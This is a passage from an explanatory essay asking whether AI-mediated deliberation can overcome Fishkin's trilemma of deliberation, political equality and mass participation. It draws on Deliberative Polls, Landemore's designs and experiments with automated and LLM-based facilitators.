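# Can AI-mediated deliberation be deep, equal and large at the same time?

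## Three democratic goals that are hard to meet together

Deliberative democracy is the idea that political decisions should rest on discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may change their minds. This has always been difficult in practice, because good discussion needs small groups, time and preparation, while a modern democracy has millions of members whose views should count equally. James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist who has organised such discussions for more than three decades, describes the difficulty as a trilemma. He argues that reformers want deliberation, political equality and mass participation, but that committing to any two tends to undermine the third.

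Researchers now use artificial intelligence to mediate between people who deliberate, and some of them think that it loosens the constraint. These systems are mostly language models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text, and then train it to follow instructions. The trained model can read a transcript, summarise it or draft a statement on request. Its output varies somewhat from run to run and depends on the organiser's instructions. Copies are cheap, so one organiser can use a model in thousands of conversations at once. The copies also share their training, so a slant in one is likely to appear in all of them.

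AI mediation means any use of a language model between participants, whether to summarise what they wrote, draft a text for them to endorse or act as facilitator. A facilitator is the person or program that runs a live discussion. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) write in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that human facilitators at Fishkin's events keep the talk civil, "encourage the diffident, restrain the loquacious" and make sure all the main arguments are heard.

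### Deliberation, political equality and mass participation

Deliberation is, at root, the weighing of arguments. For Fishkin and Luskin, a discussion is deliberative to the extent that it is informed (people support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts), balanced (contrary arguments get a hearing), conscientious (people listen as well as talk), substantive (people judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them) and comprehensive (every view with a sizeable following gets attention). Each of these is a matter of degree, so a deliberation can be more or less deep.

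One argument for deliberation is that without it, people may give pollsters opinions on issues they know nothing about. *Virtual Democratic Possibilities* (Fishkin, 2000) describes a study by George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati, in which large percentages of Americans offered an opinion on a fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975". Twenty years later, the Washington Post asked about repealing the act. It told half the sample that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did, and the answers mostly followed that cue.

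Political equality means that everyone's view has the same chance to be heard and the same weight in the result. Fishkin (2011), in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical*, uses a narrower definition, which requires only that a process give each person a theoretically equal chance of being the decisive voter. The US Senate fails this test because a voter in Rhode Island has far more say over its membership than a voter in New York. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, start from a more demanding principle set out by the democratic theorist Robert Dahl, under which a process must give each person's interests equal consideration and each person an equal right to say what those interests are. The difference matters when seats are assigned by lottery, which satisfies Fishkin's definition by giving everyone the same chance of a seat, even though most people never speak.

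Mass participation means that a large share of the affected public takes part. Fishkin sets the threshold at most of the population, and voting in a national election is the usual way to reach it. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), he values mass participation as a stand-in for universal consent, because the people who must live with a policy have actually taken part in making it.

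### The three pairings

In his 1991 book *Democracy and Deliberation*, Fishkin was mainly concerned with the tension between equality and deliberation. His evidence came from the history of American reform, in which primaries, referendums and the direct election of senators gave ordinary citizens more say but handed decisions to people who had thought about them less. His remedy was a national jury of randomly chosen party members who would question the presidential candidates at length early in the primary season. In a 1993 *Book Review*, the legal scholar Michael Fitts found the scheme ingenious but worried that meaningful participation for only a sample could worsen the decline of participation by everyone else. By 2009, in *When the People Speak*, Fishkin described a trilemma among equality, deliberation and mass participation, in which commitment to any two will routinely undermine the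 third.

A mass vote secures equality and participation. When the American states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, Rhode Island put the question directly to its freeholders in town meetings. According to Fishkin, the Constitution's supporters objected that the seaport towns could not hear or answer the country towns' arguments, and that informing every voter would take "not only three days but three months or more". They boycotted the vote and lost.

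The modern explanation for shallow mass votes comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who called the voter's condition rational ignorance. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the outcome and B what the better outcome is worth to the voter. Studying the question pays only if p × B exceeds the cost of studying it, and in a national vote p is close to zero. (A voter who cares what happens to millions of strangers has a much larger B, so the argument bites less on the public-spirited.)

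Organisers can combine deliberation with participation by letting anyone attend. Fishkin's example is the National Issues Forums, a network that the Kettering Foundation supports, in which thousands of volunteers meet in churches and schools and spend hours discussing balanced briefing materials. The discussion is serious, but the volunteers are people who already care, so their conclusions cannot represent anyone else's. Larger voluntary exercises are also open to capture by organised groups. When Time magazine asked the world to vote for the person of the century, Turks organised and Atatürk led every category, including greatest entertainer. This pairing has the thinnest evidence of the three. A few thousand forum members are only a small fraction of a population, so voluntary deliberation seems to lose equality well before it becomes a mass activity.

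The remaining pair of goals, equality and deliberation, can be combined in a mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens that resembles the population and deliberates on an issue. Athens had a similar body. After the Peloponnesian War, a decree of the Assembly could become law only if a group of citizens chosen by lot heard the arguments for and against it and approved it. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) describe modern versions ranging from citizens' juries of about two dozen people, who issue an agreed verdict, to events with two or three hundred participants.

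A small random sample can represent a large population because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 500 estimates a percentage to within about 4.4 points, 19 times out of 20, whether the country has one million people or 300 million. But almost nobody in the country takes part in the deliberation.

### A Deliberative Poll from start to finish

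Fishkin devised and trademarked a format called the Deliberative Poll. He counted more than 100 of them in 28 countries in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019), an essay that shares its title with his 2018 book. In the mid-1990s, Texas required its regulated electricity companies to consult the public on how they would supply power, and all eight used this method.

An advisory group of stakeholders first checked a briefing document written for ordinary readers. It set out the options (coal, natural gas, renewable energy, or paying for conservation so that the state needed less power) with the case for and against each. The organisers then wrote a questionnaire about those options and about people's knowledge and values. In each company's territory they surveyed a random sample and brought the participants together for a weekend, paying their expenses and an honorarium. Participants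 alternated between small groups, each with a trained moderator, and plenary sessions where panels of competing experts took questions from the groups. In the final session the state's utility commissioners answered questions. Everyone then filled in the original questionnaire again.

The result is the difference between the two surveys. Many Deliberative Polls also survey a separate random sample that does not deliberate, so that the organisers do not credit the weekend with a change that the news caused. Nobody asks the participants to agree, and the second questionnaire is confidential, which Fishkin sees as a guard against group polarisation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that jury-like groups which start out on one side of an issue tend to finish further out on the same side, but Fishkin and Luskin report that only about half the small groups in Deliberative Polls do this.

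According to Fishkin's 2019 essay, the share of participants in Texas willing to pay somewhat more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. His 2011 article gives the same two figures as a range across the eight polls, so the size of the shift is less certain than it looks. Utilities and legislators drew on the results, and the state went from last to first in wind power. Participants' knowledge also increased in a Deliberative Poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, where the share who knew how the proposal would let a prime minister remove the president rose from 16% to 73%.

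Such events are less equal on the inside than the lottery suggests. O'Flynn and Sood found that about three quarters of the people invited to 14 polls did not come. Attendance ranged from nearly 92% in a Chinese locality to 4.1% in an Argentine city, and in a Greek poll the share of women was 23% lower among those who came than among those first recruited. Participants usually know more about politics than those who decline, and the better informed speak far more during the event. Fishkin and Luskin, who pool a partly different set of polls, call the gaps between attenders and non-attenders few and modest. Both accounts can be right, because gaps that are small on average can still be large at some events.

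The philosopher Cristina Lafont has pressed hardest the question of why citizens who did not take part in a deliberation should defer to its result. Fishkin answers with a Japanese case from 2011, in which 69% of participants favoured moving the country's pensions into individually invested funds before deliberating and 29% did afterwards. Lafont asks why a citizen who still agrees with the 69% should defer to the later result when she cannot know whether she would have changed her mind too. Fishkin replies that a government has to follow some majority, and that a jury which voted both before and after a trial would convict or acquit on the later vote. That is a good argument for preferring a Deliberative Poll to an ordinary poll, but it gives a citizen who took part in neither less reason to defer.

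Survey evidence suggests that many people share her unease. In the experiments behind *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, run in the United States, Ireland and Finland, citizens were very reluctant to give mini-publics power and wanted safeguards such as a large membership. Governments sometimes give them power anyway. South Korea let a sample of nearly 500 people decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, and they voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish them.

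### A practical difficulty and not a proof

Writers often describe the trilemma as a rule that only two of deliberation, equality and participation can be achieved together. Some of Fishkin's own sentences can be read that way. In 2011 he called theories that aspire to more than two of his principles "utopian or vacuous", and on page 24 of the 2018 book they are "either unworkable or merely utopian". Those passages also count a fourth principle, non-tyranny, which bars decisions that impose severe and avoidable losses on some people. Michael Neblo, Kevin Esterling and David Lazer, political scientists who reviewed the book in a 2019 exchange with Fishkin, complained that he had not argued for the limit of two. They wrote that showing that goals are in tension does not show that a gain in one must always mean a loss in another.

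Fishkin answered that they had missed the point of the book's last part, which proposes a way to have all three. In his 2020 essay on Lafont, he calls the choice among them "apparently forced" and says it arises when a society relies on its familiar institutions. He sees "no theoretical or practical impediment" to avoiding it, except a possible lack of collective will to pay for the alternative.

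Fishkin's trilemma is an empirical claim, unlike Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective one can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Fishkin relies on observed regularities: people with one vote in millions seldom study the question, volunteers differ from everyone else, and organisers can afford to host only a few hundred people properly. The three goals would no longer conflict if nearly every citizen deliberated in good conditions and then cast one vote. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman thinks Americans have come near this a few times, at the Founding, during Reconstruction, in the New Deal and in the civil rights era, but nobody designed those moments. To do it by design, Fishkin and Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which the whole electorate would deliberate in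 local groups.

"Political will" here includes the money, the lost working day and the patience of people who would rather not take part. No country has tried it. The three goals are therefore still hard to meet together in practice, though they were never logically incompatible.

Neblo and his colleagues would also dispute judging each event separately. They treat deliberative quality as a property of a whole political system, in which one forum can supply depth and another breadth, so in their view no single event has to meet all three goals. A larger group did limit discussion in one of their own online town halls. In sessions with about 30 constituents, participants questioned a member of Congress for 35 minutes and then talked among themselves for another 25. When a senator met 175 constituents, the organisers dropped the discussion among participants because the group was too large.

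Fishkin would instead use many small groups, but a national exercise would need hundreds of thousands of them, and there aren't enough moderators. He and colleagues at Stanford have therefore been developing an automated moderator, which a Deliberative Poll on solar energy in Tokyo has used. In 2020 he wrote that its merits still had to be tested in controlled experiments.

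## What a larger group does to speaking and listening time

In the online town halls that Neblo and his colleagues organised, about 30 constituents shared a 25-minute discussion, which allowed each person about 50 seconds. If the 175 who met the senator had shared the same 25 minutes, each would have had less than nine seconds.

If one person speaks at a time and n people share a meeting of T minutes equally, each gets T/n minutes. An eight-hour day gives 12 people 40 minutes each, 100 people just under five minutes, and 1,000 people about 29 seconds. That is enough for roughly 65 words, too few to set out a view and answer an objection. Discussion therefore gets shallower as the group grows, even when everyone is patient, informed and polite.

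In *The Chairman's Problem* (1961), the French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel imagined chairing an assembly whose members all have an equal right to speak. With three hours and 12 members, he could give each a quarter of an hour, which he thought might be enough. In a large assembly, the same equal right gives each member almost no time to speak. He complained that political theorists discuss rights without asking whether people can exercise them.

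Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, fixed each person's speaking time and calculated how long a meeting would last. At ten minutes each, a committee of ten needs under two hours, a village assembly of 100 needs two full days, and a city-state of 10,000 citizens needs more than 200 eight-hour days. Dahl called this the law of time and numbers: the more citizens a democratic unit contains, the less they can take part directly and the more they must delegate. Elected representatives face the same limit. A member of the US House who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adult constituents would need more than 20 years of eight-hour days. Dahl expected little help from electronic meetings, because they remove the distance between citizens but do not reduce their number.

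Dahl grants that not everyone wants to speak, and cites a study of 1,129 town meetings held in small Vermont towns between 1970 and 1994. On average, 139 people were present at peak attendance and 45 spoke, for about five minutes each, in a meeting of almost four hours. The speakers in effect represent the people who stay silent, but nothing ensures that the two groups are alike. In Vermont, at least, the educated and affluent did not dominate. Some people still have much more influence on the arguments, even though everyone's vote counts the same.

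Small groups reduce this inequality but don't remove it. In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, the writer James Traub describes watching an online Deliberative Poll group of about a dozen people. Around half a dozen came to speak regularly, and several stayed silent.

### Speaking, listening and facilitating

Three separate things run short as a group grows: time to speak, time to listen, and people to run the discussion.

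Speaking time is the easiest to extend. People who write or meet in separate rooms do not have to wait for one another, so a million of them can state their views in the same ten minutes. This does not require AI, though machine translation can help people who do not share a language.

Listening time is much harder to extend. Suppose each person writes a 65-word opinion and reads 240 words a minute. Reading n opinions then takes n × 65 ÷ 240 minutes. For 1,000 people that is about 4.5 hours, which is long but possible in one day. For a million it is about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The group's total reading grows with the square of its size, because each newcomer adds an opinion that everybody else must read. These figures assume only one statement per person. If 1,000 people each replied to ten others, reading all the replies would take each person another 45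 hours.

France's Great National Debate of 2019 shows how listening time runs short in a large group. After the Yellow Vest protests, President Macron invited the whole population to spend two months debating taxation, public services, the environment and democracy. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore counts about 10,000 local meetings with some 500,000 participants, and 1.9 million contributions to a government website. At 65 words each, the website contributions alone would take one reader about 8,600 hours. Contributors could not reply to one another on the website, and Landemore does not know whether any officials were reading. Companies used automated text analysis to map where people agreed. About 1.5% of the population took part, and the people at the local meetings were disproportionately retired, male and sympathetic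 to Macron.

Facilitators run short because the number needed rises in proportion to the number of groups. The French local meetings had no facilitators and most of their chairs were self-appointed. Landemore saw the usual dominance by age, gender and race go unchecked.

Facilitation is the limit that AI could relax most directly. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin et al., 2025) describes an online Deliberative Poll in which an automated moderator ran 104 groups for 962 people. An hour-long meeting of all 962 would give each person less than four seconds to speak, while an hour in a group of nine gives each more than six minutes. The software can in theory run any number of groups, and participants rated it at least as highly as other participants had rated human moderators.

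AI cannot make people read faster, so it can help with listening only by changing what they read. A 500-word summary of 1,000 opinions takes about two minutes to read, instead of four and a half hours for the full 65,000 words. But the summary has only half a word for each contributor. With a million contributors, a summary of the same length would have one word for every 2,000 people.

A summary loses less when people repeat one another. In the session with 175 constituents, according to Neblo and his colleagues, most participants got an answer to something very close to their own question or comment, because their concerns fell into a fairly small number of topics. If 1,000 people make only 20 distinct points, a 500-word summary has 25 words for each point and need not lose much. The points it loses are those that few people raised, which may include the best ones, and the person or AI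 writing the summary decides which of them to keep. So a summary can damage equality as well as depth. Its readers also see opposing reasons but can't reply to the people who hold them.

Some organisers instead cut the reading by asking participants to vote on one another's short statements. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, such tools have greatly widened participation but may miss the reasoning behind the votes, which language models can at least process. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI*, McKinney and Chwalisz classify voting on statements, when used alone, as a way of mapping opinion rather than as deliberation.

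### Sampling, and the people it leaves out

The oldest way to preserve speaking and listening time is to keep the group small. Landemore puts the size beyond which deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. In 1970, Dahl proposed advisory councils of several hundred constituents drawn by lot, which *Dahl's arguments against an allotted legislature* (2010), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, discusses. A sample of that size can split into small groups and have a proper discussion.

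Lafont's objection is about everyone outside the sample. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls deference blind when you have no reason to expect the other person to decide as you would have, had you thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who knows nothing about pensions but backs a party that shares her values is not deferring blindly, because she has some reason to expect a match, even if that reason turns out to be mistaken. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin has no such reason, and Lafont thinks a citizen who adopts the verdict of a mini-public's majority is in the same position. The sample resembles the country, so it includes people who share her values and people who oppose them, and unless it is unanimous she cannot tell which side she would have joined.

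Lafont thinks a citizen cannot make a decision her own without knowing the majority's reasons for it, even if the majority is probably right. A majority might approve of editing the genes of human embryos because it thinks the practice is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. A citizen who does not know which reason prevailed cannot tell what else she would have to believe to agree, so she can only obey. Lafont also worries about deference in referendums. If passive voters followed a mini-public, a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote might win 80%, and its opponents would face a larger majority, part of which had not judged the proposal itself.

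The coin-toss comparison goes too far. If 65% of a good sample favours a proposal after deliberating, a citizen who doesn't know how she differs from the others has a 65% chance of ending up on that side. Lafont herself accepts, in reply to the philosopher Robert Goodin, that someone who defers to majorities because majority rule most often gets her what she wants is not deferring blindly. Her objection is stronger for citizens who know that they are unusual. A devout member of a small church has little reason to think that her considered view on embryos would match the national majority's.

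Fishkin also argues that outsiders need not defer blindly if they can see why participants changed their minds. In the Japanese pensions example, the main reason was clearly that participants did not want to bear the investment risk of their own retirement. Other citizens can judge whether that reason persuades them. This is a good reply for citizens who look at the reasons, but they are then doing some deliberating themselves. The limit on listening time still applies, because a country makes far more decisions than anyone can study.

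Lafont objects to mini-publics only when they decide in the public's place. She would keep them to inform voters and strengthen campaigners who are already trying to change minds. Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, see a dilemma here, because partisan and polarised societies weaken the influence of such advice. Fishkin criticises Lafont's own model, which relies on the right to challenge laws in court, for also involving very few people. She answers that a court case can improve debate among the whole public even if few people file one, just as newspapers can though few people write for them.

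Fishkin and colleagues have since listed three answers to the problem of people left out of the sample. The sample's conclusions represent what outsiders would have thought had they taken part, media coverage can introduce outsiders to the arguments, and organisers can hold deliberations for them too. The researchers think the third might be the most effective, partly because exposure to other people's deliberation may change little on polarised issues. This third approach also meets much of Lafont's demand, since people who have deliberated themselves don't need to defer to a sample.

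### Many small groups at once

Ackerman and Fishkin published their plan for Deliberation Day in 2004. As Traub describes it, voters would take part two weeks before a major national election. They would hear a debate between the candidates, meet in groups of 15 to agree on questions, and then gather in assemblies of 500, where local stand-ins for the candidates would answer them. An hour in a group of 15 gives each person four minutes to speak, whatever the size of the country. One hundred million voters would form nearly seven million groups and 200,000 assemblies.

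McKinney and Chwalisz separate five things that people mean by scaling deliberation: more participants in a process, higher levels of government, more processes, more impact on decisions and better discussion. Running small groups in parallel can raise the number of participants without making the discussion worse, which a single large meeting cannot do, but it does not persuade people to attend. Alice Siu, who works with Fishkin at Stanford, told Traub that an effort to enlist adults for deliberative events never got started because too few accepted. Traub suggests that people would volunteer more readily if they were paid, or if the subject were something like a homeless shelter in their neighbourhood. Software can do little about low turnout. McKinney and Chwalisz stress the slow work of winning over decision-makers and connecting a deliberation to real decisions, without which citizens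 have less reason to attend.

Even if everybody came, the groups would have no good way to pass reasons to one another. A nurse in one group might have an argument that would change minds in all the others, but only the other 14 people in that group would hear it. The assemblies partly solve this, because a group's question is answered in front of 500 people. But an assembly of 500 contains about 33 groups, so in an hour each group's question gets less than two minutes, and the design has no way to pass reasons from one assembly to another.

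Separate groups may also reach different conclusions for no good reason. Neblo and his colleagues worry that a discussion depends on who happens to be in the room, which would make it doubtful that deliberation can uncover a single will of the people. Landemore reports a similar argument from the French sociologist Dominique Schnapper, that even the same people would reach a different result if someone else spoke first.

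The Great National Debate offers a little evidence against this. It included 18 regional assemblies of about 100 randomly selected people each. On the environment, 12 of them separately called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. Landemore finds the agreement striking because each assembly drew on a different region, and says it apparently persuaded Macron to call a national citizens' convention on the climate. But this is only one proposal, and the assemblies were not fully independent. Each began with an hour-long presentation of the debate's provisional results, and it is unclear whether this influenced anyone.

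Linking the groups would also have a drawback. Agreement between separate groups is evidence that their reasons are good, but it is weaker evidence if the groups have already heard one another's conclusions. Landemore suggests keeping assemblies apart until each has reached a natural end, and then putting their members in contact.

### Landemore's two designs

Landemore considers two designs that would connect a very large public more fully. One is mass online deliberation, proposed by Cyril Velikanov and a co-author. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people share one virtual room, where they post, comment on and evaluate proposals, then decide. Algorithms group similar proposals to make them easier to navigate, and assign jobs such as moderating and rating to randomly drawn participants. Landemore would have AI do the moderating, grouping, editing and translating, and leave people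 only the judging.

Random assignment avoids part of the listening limit without AI. If each participant posts one opinion and reads 20 others chosen at random, the reading takes about five and a half minutes and each opinion gets 20 readers on average, whether 1,000 people take part or a million. Twenty ratings are enough to distinguish a popular idea from an unpopular one, but not to rank two that are close. But each participant sees a narrower range of opinion, since a view held by 1% of people will be missing from about four-fifths of the samples of 20.

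A Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law tested the rating step, but the rest of the design had not been tried when Landemore wrote. She doubts that the design would produce real discussion. Most people might scroll through the comments and leave the work to others, and members of vulnerable groups might go along with an emerging consensus instead of fighting for their views. Volunteers would also be unrepresentative. Velikanov worries less about this, citing the modest gaps that Fishkin and Luskin found. But Deliberative Polls choose participants at random and pay them. Open processes such as participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, usually attract an unrepresentative group.

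Landemore prefers the other design, many rotating mini-publics. She imagines placing all 67 million French people in 670,000 assemblies of 100. The organisers would then reshuffle everyone into new assemblies to discuss the same issue further, and repeat this until everyone had talked to everyone else.

She calls this too time-consuming. Each round introduces a person to at most 99 others, so meeting 67 million people would take about 677,000 rounds, or 13,000 years at one round per weekend. Arguments can spread much faster, however. If everyone who hears an argument repeats it in their next assembly, it can reach 100 people in the first round, 10,000 in the second, a million in the third and most of the country in the fourth.

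Four weekends is a lot to ask but not impossible. However, members would arrive at each new assembly with dozens of arguments from the last one and have time for only a few, so someone or something must choose which to discuss. Landemore suggests that AI could pick out promising ideas and introduce them to other assemblies before they are forgotten. The software would then have a power over the agenda that no participant has. She acknowledges that it might spread hostility to minorities, and proposes an ethics committee to check its choices.

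Landemore would end the rotation early, once people were no longer hearing much that was new, which organisers could learn by asking them or by having an AI compare the conversations. She also suggests that 10 to 15% of the population would be enough, though she admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. She thinks the 1.5% who joined France's Great National Debate were too few, and that the half of the electorate people often expect in a referendum would be too many for something as demanding as deliberation. Even 10% of France is 6.7 million people. If they all met in groups of a dozen on the same weekend, they would need more than half a million facilitators, so the design is hard to imagine without automated ones.

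It would also leave out at least 85% of the public. Unlike people who abstain from a referendum, who could have voted, those not drawn in the lottery cannot join an assembly. Landemore can reply only that everyone's name was in the draw. Lafont's question about deference still applies to everyone left out. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, the published version of her chapter, Landemore answers the title question with "a qualified yes".

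### Three tests for an escape

A use of AI frees a public from the trilemma only if it passes three tests at once.

1. Do participants meet and answer opposing reasons? Reading a fair account of the other side is only half of this. Participants also need a chance to reply to people who will consider what they say.
2. Does each participant have equal influence on the result? Equal votes are not enough if a facilitator or a summary gives some people's reasons more exposure than others'. Unequal speaking time matters too, though less if the quiet members' reasons reach the group by another route.
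3. Can most of the affected public take part? Software that could host millions does not pass if only a small and unusual fraction would ever come, and neither does a lottery that offers most people no place.

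## AI support before and during small-group discussion

Trained facilitators are expensive as well as scarce. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up 316 meeting facilitators on an American hiring site and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. A tenth of the French population would need half a million facilitators, who would cost $750 million a day at the lower rate, if that many existed.

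Software that does the facilitator's job removes this limit, because organisers no longer have to find a trained person for every dozen participants. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that each additional participant then costs only computing time, which has become roughly ten times cheaper every year for output of the same quality. Organisers still have to recruit and pay participants.

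Some existing systems only manage turns and time, while others summarise the discussion, call on quiet members or argue against an emerging consensus. A language model can also help each participant prepare before the group meets.

### The Stanford platform

The automated moderator that ran 104 groups for Fishkin and his colleagues is part of a video platform. Three of the platform's developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it had more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. At the largest event, in December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse. They spoke 19 languages and filled 890 rooms over four sessions. Without the automated moderator, the organisers would have needed 1,736 hours of work from trained human moderators who spoke those languages.

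The software assigns people to rooms at random as they arrive, ideally 8 to 15 per room. Microphones are off by default, and anyone who wants to speak clicks a button to join a queue that the whole room can see. Each speaker has 45 seconds, enough for about 100 words, and can then rejoin the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask what the speaker meant, and the speaker's clock stops while they do.

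If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone a prompt. If one person has been silent for about three minutes, it prompts that person privately, which a human facilitator can hardly do without the whole room noticing. Some prompts ask for a view on a particular argument. The software uses a live transcript to find which arguments in the briefing materials the group has discussed least, and suggests one of those.

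The agenda usually has three to six topics, each with arguments for and against that people have checked beforehand. Any member can call a private vote on moving to the next topic, and the vote passes with a majority of the votes cast and at least two in favour. On every topic but the last, the software moves the group on once it has used 120% of the allotted time. In the final 15 minutes, members each write a question for a panel of experts, rank the questions, improve the best ones together and choose two. Software then groups similar questions from all the rooms within minutes, so that the panel can answer a short list that represents many rooms. This partly solves a problem with Deliberation Day, where an assembly would have had less than two minutes for each group's question.

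An hour-long session with a question-writing phase leaves little time for argument. Writing questions takes 15 minutes and recorded instructions take about five. The remaining 40 minutes allow 53 full turns. With four topics, that is about 13 turns per topic, so each member of a group of ten can make one point on each topic, but few can answer a reply. The time limit prevents long speeches, but members can exchange objections and answers only if there are more sessions or some members stay quiet.

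People also leave early, and participants in the 2022 event spent an average of only 2.4 of the roughly five scheduled hours in their rooms. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that online events make it easier to agree to take part, but also easier not to follow through. They add that online participants lose the coffee breaks and shared meals where strangers at in-person events get to know one another.

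Language models play only a small part in this system. The queue, timers and votes follow fixed rules, and the developers gave the software no personality so that participants would talk to one another. AI produces the transcripts, tracks the arguments and flags abusive language. After a flag, the software polls the other members of the room and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. An event therefore still needs some staff, but far fewer than one per room.

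Supervisors cannot listen to 890 rooms, so organisers also need a way to check the quality of the discussions. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate individual contributions from the transcripts. The ratings are somewhat noisy, but they are ready soon after the event and need no human readers.

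### Comparisons with human moderators

Most of the evidence that Deliberative Polls work came from face-to-face events, as Fishkin and his colleagues acknowledge in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared a Japanese Deliberative Poll on the platform with an earlier in-person, human-moderated one on a very similar topic. Judging by surveys and participation data, the two performed equally well. It also found preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online than in person, and that participation was fairly even across income and education.

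The two events had different participants, and one was online and the other in person, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the moderator from that of the medium. The online event could have matched the older one even with a worse moderator if talking from home made shy people more willing to speak.

A Finnish experiment from November 2023, reported by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues in *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, can separate them. The organisers drew a random sample of 30,000 Finns, of whom 671 took part. They randomly assigned the participants to discuss in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. All of them discussed the same four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel taxes, in groups of about ten, with the same briefing materials and a chance to question experts.

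Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, reports that support for legalising cannabis rose, support for cutting fuel taxes fell, and participants' experience of the discussions differed little between settings. The automated version was considerably cheaper. A similar trial in Nepal, where participants used audio only, produced mostly similar results, according to Gelauff and colleagues (2026).

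This is good evidence that an automated moderator can replace a human one in a Deliberative Poll without changing the result much, but weaker evidence that the discussions were equally good. If opinions shifted mostly because of the briefing materials and experts, they would shift in the same way with a good moderator, a bad one or none. The Finnish experiment cannot rule this out because it had no group that received the materials but skipped the discussion.

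### Groups whose members know different things

Language models can do much more than keep time. To test whether a more active facilitator helps, researchers often use a hidden profile task, in which a group must choose the best of several options and each member has only some of the relevant facts. Together, the facts favour one option, but most or all members see a subset that favours another. Groups often choose wrongly because they spend their time on the facts everybody already has.

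Alsobay and colleagues gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 online groups. Each group had five decision-makers and ten minutes of text chat to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, with each good fact worth one point and each bad fact minus one. Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member saw gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members began by wrongly favouring Myloria.

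The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a single message at the start urging everyone to share what they knew, a sixth participant acting as facilitator, or OpenAI's language model GPT-4o acting as facilitator. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o could see any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever a participant addressed it. The human facilitators were ordinary recruits without training, so the experiment does not compare the model with professionals.

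| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| One message at the start | 44% | 21% |
| Untrained human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, probably because the model called on people. In an average discussion, 68% of the model's messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never addressed anyone directly. The most active members shared no more facts than they would have without the model, so the increase seems to have come from members who would otherwise have added nothing.

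Decisions did not improve; the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. If the groups with the model had added up the facts that their members mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. By the same method, 60% of unassisted groups would have chosen it, so the additional facts made little difference to which city was ahead. Groups seemed to give more weight to facts about Myloria than to facts about the other cities, perhaps because everyone had favoured it at the start.

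Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did find better decisions. They asked 414 people in 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional, and participants knew that the best candidate had the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each saw two more that the others didn't. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the other two had three each, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate. The groups chatted for at least five minutes and then voted. The researchers counted a decision as correct only if all three members chose A.

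The facilitator in this experiment used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and intervened only when it seemed useful. Each time someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment:

- A summary of the discussion scored higher when the group was discussing several things at once or someone asked what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten messages, or had spoken only in general terms.
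- A devil's advocate message, which makes the case for a rival candidate, scored higher when the group agreed quickly and nobody had raised an objection.

A score fell if the facilitator had recently made the same kind of intervention. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that intervention as a message of fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stayed silent. If somebody posted while GPT-5 was writing, the system dropped the message and started again from the updated conversation. In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, while in others each member had their own facilitator whose messages only they saw.

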